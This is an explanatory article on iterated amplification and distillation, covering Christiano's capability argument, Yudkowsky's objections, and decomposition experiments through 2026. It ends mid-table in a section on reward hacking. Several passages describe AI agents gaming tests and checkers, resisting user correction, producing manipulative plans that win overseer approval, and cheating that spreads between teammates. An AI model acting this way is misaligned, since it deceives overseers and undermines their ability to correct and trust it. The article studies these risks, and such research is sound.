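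Ω's capabilities depend on how the copies communicate. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) distinguishes a weak HCH, whose members can only ask and answer questions, from a strong HCH, whose members can also contact each other directly and share an external memory. Zhu thinks even the weak version could reproduce the intellectual work of an economy the size of the United States. The strong version could carry out any computation. According to Zhu, Christiano had come to mean the strong version when he wrote HCH without qualification.

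Ω also depends on the people at its core. Yudkowsky compared two Go programs to show this. AlphaGo's training gets feedback from outside the network, because the rules determine who won. The other program is hypothetical and starts with a network that chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to go straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, run it further from there, and repeat. If the original network would have stopped improving at some point, this procedure also stops there, since nothing outside the network shows whether its moves are good. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people, even ones who each have little time, to eventually reach good enough answers.

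### Why the last agent should match the benchmark

Christiano's argument for matching the benchmark concerns levels of capability. Let x be an agent's level, x⁺ the level of the amplified system that uses it, and r the level that the learning algorithm reaches when developers train it directly. In a simple form, the argument requires the following:

- For every level up to r, there is some agent that falls short of that level but reaches it when people amplify it.
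- Amplifying a better agent gives a better system: if x ≤ y, then x⁺ ≤ y⁺. Christiano calls this being monotonic.
- Distillation produces an agent at least as capable as the lesser of x⁺ and r.

Suppose that levels are whole numbers and that the best agent in the sequence has level s, below r. Some agent below level s + 1 must reach that level when amplified. This agent may not be in the sequence, but its level is at most s, so the best agent in the sequence is at least as good. Because amplification is monotonic, that best agent also reaches at least s + 1 when amplified. Distillation then produces an agent at the lower of that amplified level and r, which is at least s + 1. This contradicts the assumption that the best agent in the sequence has level s, so the sequence must reach r. For example, if amplification doubles an agent's level and r is 100, an agent that starts at 10 goes to 20,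 40 and 80, and then to 100, the most the learning algorithm can reach.

If levels vary continuously, there is no next level, and the gains could shrink forever. Suppose each round closes half of the remaining distance to level 1, so the agents are at 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. They never reach 1, even if an agent exactly at 1 could jump to 2. Christiano's condition rules this out by requiring that, for each level, some agent strictly below it ends up above it after amplification. Here, some agent below 1 would have to jump past 1. The sequence would eventually overtake that agent and then jump past 1 as well.

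### Where the argument has a gap

Christiano pictures capability levels as a complete lattice rather than a line. Two levels may be incomparable, but any set of levels has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. If each level is a set of skills, the least upper bound of two levels is their union and the greatest lower bound is their intersection. Distillation then keeps whichever of the amplified system's skills the learning algorithm can learn. Christiano wrote that a careful version of his argument still shows that the agents match the benchmark after finitely many rounds, though he warned that it rests on a "leaky abstraction" of capabilities.

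The following check, which is not Christiano's, uses two skills: reading an ancient script and knowing the language behind it. Someone who can read the script might learn the language from surviving texts, and someone who knows the language might decipher the script. We assume that a person with neither skill cannot start learning either, and that the learning algorithm can learn both.

| Skills of the agent | Skills after amplification |
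|---|---|
| Neither | Neither |
| Script only | Both |
| Language only | Both |
| Both | Both |

This example meets all the conditions listed above. An agent that starts with either the language or the script can acquire the other, amplification is monotonic, and distillation loses nothing. Yet an agent that starts with neither skill never improves.

If capabilities are ordered on a line, the best agent in the sequence is always at least as good as the agent known to cross the next level, but if they form a lattice, the crossing agent may have a skill that no agent in the sequence has, so we can't infer anything about the sequence from its success.

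Christiano's stricter wording excludes the example, but it requires far too much. An agent strictly below the level of knowing only the script has neither skill, and one round of amplification must take it strictly above that level, which means giving it both skills. With a hundred separate skills, the same reasoning applies to each, so one round would have to give an agent with no skills all hundred.

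Reachability gives a better condition. Suppose a chain of policies leads from the starting agent to the benchmark, and the learning algorithm can learn every policy in it. If the agent in training is at least as good as the current policy in the chain, then amplifying it gives a system at least as good as amplifying that policy. This system can match the next policy in the chain, and the learning algorithm can learn that policy, so distillation produces an agent at least as good. Repeating these steps produces an agent at least as good as the benchmark. If amplification is monotonic, developers also don't have to choose a worse policy on purpose, since a worse policy never gives a better amplified system.

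The policies in the chain have to be learnable because otherwise an improvement from amplification may not carry over to the next agent. Suppose people with an agent's help gain only a skill that the network cannot learn, and they need that skill to gain anything else. Distillation loses the skill, so the next round starts where the last one did.

The repaired argument is valid, but it assumes most of what Christiano wanted to prove, which is that no obstruction lies between the starting agent and the benchmark. In the two-skill example, there is an obstruction between having neither skill and having at least one. The example also has two fixed points, "neither" and "both," so an agent that starts with neither skill gains none through repeated amplification. Developers could avoid this by starting with an agent that already has one of the skills, perhaps from training on human text, but they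 would then have to make sure that this agent is benign.

Amplification might also fail to be monotonic. An agent that gives better answers alone but explains them less clearly could be a worse assistant.

### Problems that no single copy can understand

The most troubling possible obstructions are ideas too complicated for any one copy to understand. Christiano's example was a very good textbook on general relativity. If each copy of H works for only one day and has never encountered calculus, there may be no series of lessons that would get a copy to understand relativity in that time. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano offered no solution and said it "sounds like a hard problem."

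Yudkowsky similarly challenged him to explain how a large group of agents could invent Hessian-free optimization if each ran for one day, started out knowing only arithmetic, and could understand algebra by the end of the day. Martens, in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (2010), developed a version of this technique for training deep neural networks. It uses information about how the slope of the error changes as the network's weights change, but doesn't write out the full table of this information, the Hessian. That table has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. Yudkowsky chose this technique because he could think of no everyday comparison that would let someone without calculus use the idea in a design, whereas second derivatives at least resemble acceleration.

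He ruled out in advance any answer in which the agents simply carry out the steps of an intelligent program they don't understand, like a dog trained to operate a computer. The restriction also matters for safety, because he doubted that the agents' good intentions would carry over to a program whose purpose none of them could understand.

Christiano answered that people can divide a theory among themselves. One person might represent constraint A, another constraint B, and a third the claim that only reality satisfies both. He argued that people can divide anything they can write formally, including calculus, in this way. With intuition, a mathematician quickly reaches results that would take longer with the formal rules, but amplification doesn't need to be fast. For flashes of insight, he suggested searching through a very large number of proposals. The difficulty is then to judge them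 safely, because a powerful search might find a proposal that deceives the judges.

This reply is most convincing when the agents are using calculus that someone has already written down. Yudkowsky's agents have to invent something, which requires deciding which formal ideas are worth having, and Christiano's account of that step depends on search.

#### How long each copy works

In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter doubted that a group could replace a year's work by an outstanding scientist. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another (about 1,900 years of work in total), could really fail to match one scientist working for a year. The commenter conceded that they probably could match the scientist, but not if each had only ten minutes. The commenter argued that ten million scientists working for ten minutes each (about 190 years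 in total) would not replace one scientist working for a week unless they acted as components of a machine they did not understand.

The commenter's reason was the time it takes to catch up. If it takes two days to absorb what earlier scientists found, someone with a week still has five days to add to it, but someone with ten minutes never finishes catching up. A longer project leaves more to absorb, so even a week may eventually be too short. Another participant expected this in creative science and engineering, where a newcomer might spend the whole week catching up and then leave. Christiano's solution is to spread the group's knowledge over many people, so that nobody has to catch up on everything. He said it was an open question whether this works.

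Zhu considers how people without calculus might design a rocket. He thinks a weak HCH would struggle. In a strong HCH, the accumulated knowledge could stay in the shared memory while people act as workers in a larger system, like ants in a colony. He says he is still somewhat confused about the details. This is also worryingly similar to the answer Yudkowsky ruled out, because an ant does not understand what its colony is doing.

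#### Long reflection and small contexts

Zhu also argues from very long reflection. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that, at each step down from 180 to 160, 140 and 120, a person needs 100 years to make the progress that someone one step higher makes in a year. Then a person with an IQ of 120 needs

2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years.

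Zhu argues that people have poor intuitions about what so much time could achieve. But the factor of 100 is an assumption, and it has to apply to every part of the work. The dispute is over whether the proof needs even one idea that the slower thinker would never have, since no amount of extra time would make up for that.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that any computable problem has a recursive decomposition, and that the decomposition can greatly reduce how much context a model needs at once. With a working context of size S, a recursive model can solve problems that need computation time exponential in S, whereas a standard model would need a context of exponential size. The recursive model needs less context because it attends to only one call at a time. For example, a procedure that calls itself twice at each of 30 levels makes about a billion calls at the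 bottom level, but only about 30 calls are unfinished at any moment.

Small contexts therefore do not rule out solving large problems. The theorem holds even if the workers mechanically run someone else's program, without finding the decomposition themselves or understanding why its steps lead to a good answer. Yudkowsky's challenge, however, requires a decomposition that the agents can discover and whose steps they can judge.

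Christiano thought that experiments could resolve much of the disagreement. He recommended starting with groups of people, each with limited time, and giving them concepts slightly too complicated for any one of them to grasp alone. He thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break down a task like inventing Hessian-free optimization without acting as mere components, and he hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two. When a reader asked about them two years later, he reported reasonable progress on physics questions he considered easier, but said it had been much slower than he had hoped.

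## Experiments comparing decomposed training with direct training

The demonstrations Christiano hoped for, in which people split up a task, would have tested the amplification half of his scheme but not the training half. Christiano and colleagues tested the training half in 2018, using a short program in place of the human overseer. They compared iterated amplification with ordinary training on correct answers. This was a small-scale test of the performance requirement, because the directly trained network served as the benchmark.

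### Five small tasks

In each task the agent, X, receives a list of facts and answers questions about them. The overseer, H, is a hand-written program that can split a question into simpler ones. The last column of the table gives the number of calls to H during training.

| Task | Facts | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A rule for shuffling 64 items | Where is an item after k shuffles? | Find where it is after half of them, then go on from there | 7,000 |
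| Expression evaluation | A table for a function f, and 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Union find | A set of trees with 64 vertices in all, and one labeled vertex in each tree | What is the label in x's tree? | Find a vertex on the way to the label, then ask about that vertex | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | A network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first point on the route, ask how far it is from there, add 1 | 24,000 |
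| Wildcard search | A number for every string of six bits | What is the total for all strings that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

Suppose the question is where an item ends up after 13 shuffles. H asks X where the item is after six, then asks where six more shuffles would move it from the position X gave. H then looks up where one further shuffle moves it. Lookups are always correct, but H never sees the whole list of facts, and nobody tells it the right answer to the original question.

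At first X answers at random, so H can correctly answer only the questions it can settle by lookups, such as those involving two or three shuffles. X learns to answer these directly. H can then use X's answers to work out questions involving four to seven shuffles, which X learns in turn, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

If H were a person, calling H for every training example would cost far too much, so a second network, H′, learned to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers. H′ and X together then produced the question-and-answer pairs that X learned from. Each pair involved only one level of splitting, because X answered the subquestions directly. Once trained, X answers a question in one step, without splitting it, and may use a method quite unlike H's.

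For shortest paths, H relies partly on search. It asks X for the first point on the route, then gets a second candidate by either asking again or picking a random neighbor. If both are valid next steps, H keeps the one X estimates to be closer to the destination. This task needed the most calls to H.

### How close it came to direct training

Iterated amplification learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than direct training. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, roughly a thousand times fewer, because learning how to split a question is much easier than learning to answer it.

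Amplification also used about twice as much computation per question. Producing a training pair took three to ten calls each to X and H′, and X trained on each pair about ten times. In Christiano's overhead formula, with H′ as the overseer, r is therefore about 1 in 10 and c is at most around 10. Their product is close to 1, which means an overhead of about 100% before counting the extra training steps. Christiano had said he would be happy with 20%. He and his colleagues produced the pairs in parallel on a separate machine, which saved time but didn't reduce the computation.

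The result is more impressive than the tasks suggest, because X's teacher relied on X. Training moved on to larger problems whenever X could predict at least 85% of its teacher's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. The two could have come to agree on wrong answers, but on these tasks they did not, probably because every chain of questions ended in lookups that returned correct facts.

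It is harder to say whether the directly trained model was a fair benchmark. It learned from correct answers, which nobody has for the tasks amplification is meant for, so in that respect the standard was too high. But it learned only by imitation, unlike the search-based benchmark that worried Christiano.

### What the 2018 tasks leave out

Every task came with a known decomposition that works, so the obstructions described in the previous section could not arise. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments gave no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a network could learn the messy decompositions that people would use. They expected that imitating a real overseer might take a high-quality language model and far more data. They also had to choose a range of practice questions that included every subquestion H would ask, which is easy for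 shuffles but much harder for economic policy.

The experiments did not test any form of attack. Fixed random procedures generated the facts and questions, and nobody searched for inputs that would make X misbehave. H was a program a few lines long, so it had none of the human weaknesses that security amplification is supposed to reduce. The results are therefore evidence about whether the last agent can match a benchmark, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it would be benign.

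### People working in small pieces

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, had suggested a game to test decomposition with people. Ben Goldhaber ran it from September to November 2018 with help from Ought, a research organization that studied how to break up intellectual work. The 103 volunteers were programmers, and the problems came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Each player read any notes and code left by earlier players, worked for ten minutes, and then handed the problem to someone who had never seen it.

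The players started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, or 13 to 60 hours for all 40. The comparison is somewhat biased against the relay, because the players had little practice working this way and spread their time thinly, with only 25 problems getting more than five players.

Players had much the same difficulties that critics of short working times had predicted. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes and spending the whole turn reading them. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on a program with one wrong line, and the error was still there at the end. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left them a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

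In the relay, everyone could see the whole problem. Ought (2020) tested a stricter arrangement, in which people judged one step of an argument without seeing the others. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against each step. The judges had not read the review. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step in its argument.

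The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, averaging about four steps, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly, compared with 65% for one level and 51% for calling every claim false. The two-level version accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

These figures are optimistic, because Ought chose the passing mark for each depth after seeing the judgments. With other passing marks, accuracy for two levels of argument fell to between 55% and 67%. The results don't show that the second level of argument helped.

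One mistake shows how each judge's limited view made some false arguments harder to catch. The false claim was that a film features high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats." The reviewer meant that they were immature adults. The full review made this clear, but no quotation short enough to use as a rebuttal did. About half of the experts were arguing for claims they believed to be false, so this experiment came closer to testing an attack than the 2018 tasks did.

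### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) returned to training, this time with human overseers and a task that matters to people. The team was at OpenAI, and Christiano was one of its managers. They used language models from the GPT-3 family, which could process only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, but the training books averaged more than 100,000 words.

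A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarized the passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. To train it, people wrote example summaries and chose the better of two summaries by the model. They compared each summary only with the text it summarized, which at higher levels consisted of summaries by a model. Nobody had to read a whole book to produce a training example, which would have made each example cost more than 50 times as much.

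For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received these ratings too. On average, the model's summaries scored much lower than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

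Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because mistakes at lower stages carried into higher ones. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. The process can't capture some themes, such as a resentment that builds through details too minor for any chapter summary to include.

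Training at the higher levels brought little benefit. Models trained only on the opening group of passages and their joint summary did about as well as models trained on every level, and the last full-scale model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected that one cause was a mismatch between training and use. A retrained model writes different low-level summaries, so its inputs at the higher levels differ from those it was trained on. Iterated amplification would face the same problem in every round, because each round replaces the helpers.

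The book-summarization experiment had no directly trained model for comparison, because the task had been split to avoid the cost of whole-book training data. The closest thing to such a comparison uses BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries, on which researchers had fine-tuned T5, an 11-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Word overlap with the reference summaries (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|
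| Recursive, 175 billion parameters, better version | 43.2 |
| T5, trained on BookSum, 11 billion parameters | 39.5 |
| Recursive, 6 billion parameters | 36.8 |

The large recursive model beat T5 and the small one did not, so size may explain the large model's advantage as well as method does. Wu and colleagues also left out the last step of the scheme, which is to train a single model to summarize a whole book directly. That model would have needed a much larger context window, and it would not have saved much computation because most of the computation went into the lowest level.

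### Splitting questions without further training

Much of the later work tested whether splitting a question helps a language model that has already finished training. One example is Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), in which a developer designs a way to split up science questions, compares the results with known good answers, finds the step that failed and splits it further. The gains came mostly from helping the model use long texts. The design process also requires known good answers, while amplification is supposed to work where there are none.

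In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured how much performance a model loses when it answers subquestions in isolation. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. In one condition, the model reasoned step by step before answering (chain of thought). In another, it wrote and answered subquestions within a single context. In a third, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context without seeing the original question, much as the copies do in amplification.

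They also tested whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. In one test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed, as it should if the model relied on what it wrote. In another test, they had the user suggest a wrong answer and measured how much accuracy fell.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Effect of a wrong suggestion on accuracy |
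|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, after worked examples | 79.7% | not applicable | −16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | −21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | −29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | −9.2 points |

Writing out subquestions lowered accuracy by almost nothing. Answering them in isolation lowered it by another 3.8 points, partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question. But isolation also kept the user's suggestion away from the copies that answered the subquestions. Subtracting the accuracy each method lost to misleading suggestions from its average gives about 73% for isolated subquestions and 65% for chain of thought, so isolated subquestions are more accurate when the user is misleading, despite their lower average.

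This is a small example of a trade-off between safety and performance, tested on only one model and four sets of questions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that training a model to answer by decomposition might reduce the loss in performance, but did not try it. They cite 2022 work in which Snell and others, as in the 2018 experiments, trained a model to reproduce the better answers it gives when using decomposition.

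### A million steps with a known strategy

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle as finely as possible. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models working alone could reliably solve the puzzle only up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves.

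Meyerson and colleagues assigned each move to separate calls of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a simple strategy: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It made no errors over the whole puzzle, whereas a model that makes one error in a thousand steps would make about a thousand.

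A cheap model completed a task that much stronger models had failed. But the prompt contained the whole strategy, and a short conventional program could carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish producing a plan (insight) from following one (execution), and they set out to test only execution. Yudkowsky's challenge about Hessian-free optimization concerns insight.

A smaller experiment did require the system to find its own decomposition. In some calls, the model proposed ways to break a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, and in others it voted on the proposals and on the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is evidence that a model can choose how to split a problem, though textbooks explain how to split multiplication problems.

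Neither experiment trained a model on the results, and nor did a commercial comparison reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. Claude Fable 5 planned the work and gave it to copies of a weaker model, Sonnet 5. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, the team achieved 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost. Amplification requires a team to outperform the agent inside it, which this team did not do.

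### Agent teams that write proofs

In 2026, much larger teams divided up work without being given every step. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its agents rewrote Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof from 1995 in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, the agents took 11 days, with only occasional high-level guidance from people. They wrote 13 million lines and proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final version used 29,500 of them.

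How the agents shared their work mattered a great deal. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that an early attempt stalled because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a tool that keeps a shared record of which theorems depend on which. This record is close to the external memory in Christiano's most powerful version of amplification. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database.

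The company Axiom Math used a similar approach for the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry. Its agents turned it into about 16 million lines of Lean. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, quotes an employee who said people imposed only a loose hierarchy and the agents found tasks for themselves. So language models can divide a very large intellectual project into parts that fit together, which was mostly a hope in 2018.

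The agents had a proof checker, which iterated amplification has to do without. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, no matter who wrote it or why. Once an agent has proved a theorem, the others can rely on it without reading the proof or inheriting mistakes from it. This is why tens of thousands of pieces could fit together, whereas errors had built up over just a few levels of book summaries. Agents can also fail any number of times, because Lean rejects the failed proofs. Lean therefore automates most of the evaluation that Christiano's search for flashes of insight would require.

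Christiano and colleagues had in mind questions such as which of two transit system designs is better for a city. A good answer depends on how people weigh costs, risks and the needs of different passengers, and no program can check it. If one copy of the AI gives a bad estimate, the error carries into the answers that depend on it unless another copy or the overseer notices.

Even in mathematics, a checker can't verify that a statement matches what its author meant. Mereja reports that Anthropic needed a separate comparison to confirm that its agents had proved the standard version of Fermat's theorem. Axiom initially had a Lean expert teach its agents a human sense of taste. Checkers can also be faulty. In the summer of 2026, a bug in Lean briefly let through an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. Training that rewards an agent for passing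 the checker would also reward it for finding such a bug.

Lean provides an automatic reward, so developers can also train a model to write proofs directly by reinforcement learning. The success of these teams therefore doesn't show that decomposition can make up for a missing reward. But proofs would allow a much harder version of the 2018 comparison. Developers could train one model by reinforcement learning with Lean, and another only on the work of a team that has no access to Lean and has to judge its own arguments by splitting them up. They could then use Lean to score both models and measure how often the team had accepted invalid arguments.

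## Keeping every agent benign from round to round

One malign agent anywhere in the sequence could make every later agent malign, because each agent helps to train the next. Christiano argues by induction that this won't happen. The human overseer H is benign. Distillation turns a benign overseer into a benign agent, and amplification turns a benign agent into a benign team, which then serves as the next overseer. If both steps always keep the AI benign, every agent in the sequence is benign.

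Distillation needs a reward that reflects the overseer's judgment. It also needs the agent to be robust, which means staying benign on inputs unlike its training data, even if it becomes incompetent there. Amplification needs a way to combine agents without giving the team new aims. The induction solves neither problem, but it lets researchers work on them separately.

| Step | What must hold | How it can fail |
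|---|---|---|
| Start | H wants to help the users, and the first agent learns this from H | H is careless or selfish, or the agent learns something else |
| Amplification | A team of benign agents is benign | One copy fails at random, bad behavior spreads between copies, or the team pursues an aim that no member chose |
| Distillation | The new agent is benign on every input, including inputs nobody tried | The agent learns a different aim that produces the same behavior in training |

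*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, questions whether there is a single property to preserve, because most systems are safe only for certain tasks and with limited power. A spam filter, for example, is safe as long as it can't affect which messages people send. Let Tₙ be the tasks of the agent in round n, and Pₙ the policies it can choose from. Developers can plausibly check that the next agent is still safe on Tₙ with Pₙ, but that agent will work on Tₙ₊₁ with Pₙ₊₁, which may be very different. Christiano's definition avoids part of this objection because it concerns an agent's aims and not the damage it could do. The objection still applies if those aims change with the agent's situation.

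### Random failures compound

Suppose an agent fails at random once in a billion calls, a team makes 1,000 calls to it, and a single failure spoils the result. If p is the agent's failure rate, the team's is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1,000p when p is small. The table assumes that each new agent imitates its team exactly, including its failures.

| Rounds completed | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
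| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | Practically 100% |

The problem is so severe because the agent learns by imitation. It could instead be trained by reinforcement learning, with an overseer's approval on a scale from 0 to 1 as the reward. An overseer that fails 1% of the time would then change the average reward for an action by at most 0.01, so the agent should still avoid anything the overseer strongly disapproves of. Christiano thought this kind of training might still leave some chance of a bad decision, which later rounds would multiply.

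Reliability amplification lowers the failure rate again. In the simplest version, three independent copies vote and the majority wins. If each copy fails with probability p, the majority fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 1%, this is about 0.03%. If the copies vote on every call before the team uses the answer, a round of 1,000 calls fails with probability about 3,000p². That is less than p whenever p is below 1 in 3,000, so an agent that starts below this level becomes more reliable with every round. An agent that fails 1% of the time needs two layers of voting, with nine copies per call. Each call then fails about once in 3.8 million times, and the round fails about 0.03% of the time.

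The million-step Towers of Hanoi run relied on votes like these, but every move in that puzzle had one right answer. Many questions have several good answers, so copies that disagree may all be right. Christiano therefore proposed that three copies talk for a while and each suggest an action. Each copy then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the group picks at random among the suggestions with the most votes. Two bad copies would outvote a good one, but if each copy is independently bad 1% of the time, at least two are bad only about 0.03% of the time.

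The important case is when exactly one of the three copies is bad, which happens about 3% of the time. If the two good copies can't tell good suggestions from bad ones, the group picks the bad one a third of the time. The group therefore picks a bad suggestion about 1% of the time overall, which is no better than a single copy.

Christiano named further difficulties:

- On a long task, three good copies may have three different plans. Once the group takes a step that makes sense only under one copy's plan, it depends on that copy, unless the copies have agreed on a plan that any of them can continue.
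- A bad copy that is much smarter than the others can suggest harm too subtle for them to notice.
- Time the copies spend criticizing each other is time they don't spend on the problem.

Voting therefore costs some capability. Suppose it divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, while capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. Developers can gain both capability and reliability by combining the two if

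Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, suppose a round of capability amplification multiplies failures by 1,000 and adds six units of capability, while each vote divides failures by 33 and reduces capability by one unit. Two votes then divide failures by about 1,100, more than offsetting the round's increase, and leave a net gain of four units. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that real procedures would satisfy the condition.

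All these figures assume that copies fail independently. If a clever argument can persuade any copy to sabotage the work, it will persuade all ten copies that read it. If every copy fails on the same 1% of inputs, the vote fails on those inputs too. If some input makes each copy fail 60% of the time, the majority fails on it about 65% of the time, so voting makes failure more likely. Christiano calls an input that consistently causes bad behavior an attack, and leaves attacks to security amplification.

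### A team with an aim that no member chose

Yudkowsky's main objection would stand even if no copy ever failed. When he asked Christiano what the amplified system would look like before training compressed it into one agent, Christiano described people who each work for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy," after the philosopher John Searle's story of a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language. Yudkowsky remarked that even if the whole system understands Chinese, the person inside can't use it to order the food they like.

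For the same reason, Yudkowsky doubted that the agents' good intentions would make the whole system aligned. Letting the agents break the rules when they see fit doesn't help, because they can't tell whether a step serves a good purpose or a terrible one. He wanted to know what narrower assumption the scheme depends on.

Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, but denied inferring that the whole is aligned because its parts are. He thinks bad aims result from particular optimization pressures, such as a search for whatever gets the highest score. His plan is to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimization, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such optimization, and repeat.

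This answers the charge of bad logic, but someone then has to recognize problematic optimization before a team begins it. Christiano's example suggests that this is difficult. A team asks, "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" A helpful assistant might ask either question, but together they start a search through all possible behavior for whatever scores highest on an imperfect description. If preventing the user from correcting the description scores well, the search may select it.

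Christiano concluded that the human must be sensible and must also know which kinds of optimization lead to incorrigible behavior and avoid starting them. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might manage this today, but he expected it to go well mainly because he expected theoretical progress.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives a simpler case. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents suggests increasing the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know why views matter, increases the number by counting every view three times.

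Selection can also give a team a bad aim that nobody intended. In one scenario from *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, H runs many copies of an agent on the same problem and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then favors whatever gets H's approval fastest. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is manipulative and H accepts such plans twice as often as honest ones. If each new agent reproduces the mix of accepted plans, the odds of manipulation double every round, and about half of the plans are manipulative after ten rounds. A test for corrupted agents creates the same pressure, because it favors agents that look honest. Christiano had a similar worry about ideas and habits that spread through a team because they are good at spreading. He thought that reliability and security amplification, applied to whole groups, could probably deal with this, but he lacked the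 tools to analyze it.

### Errors that shrink

Christiano wanted to preserve corrigibility because small errors should then shrink from round to round. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes how this might work. If a corrigible agent is unsure what its overseer would approve of, it asks. The overseer's assistants answer if they are confident and otherwise ask the human.

A simple model, which is not Christiano's, shows how much this could matter. Let eₙ be the total error after n rounds. Each round adds new error d, and the agents find and remove a fraction c of the old error:

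eₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)eₙ + d

If each round adds error d and the agents correct none of it, the error after 100 rounds is 100d. If they remove 10% of the error each round, it never exceeds 10d, so even weak correction keeps the error bounded. But if c, the fraction removed, is negative because agents defend their mistakes and build on them, the error grows exponentially.

The case for a positive c is mostly an analogy with people who care about the truth. They know they have biases, look for ways to remove them, and tend to get better at it over time. Wei Dai warned that corrigibility might be as sensitive to errors as learning human values directly, and he doubted that it survives when each copy sees only a fragment of a task. Self-correction also works only while an agent still wants correction. It doesn't help in the YouTube example, where each agent may be willing to accept correction but none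 can see what is wrong.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

If an agent's behavior depends on its teammates, testing it alone reveals little about what a team of copies will do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this dependence with six frontier models. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

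Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents cheated if they made the faulty test pass anyway, usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't.

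The results in the table come from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments.

| Situation | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
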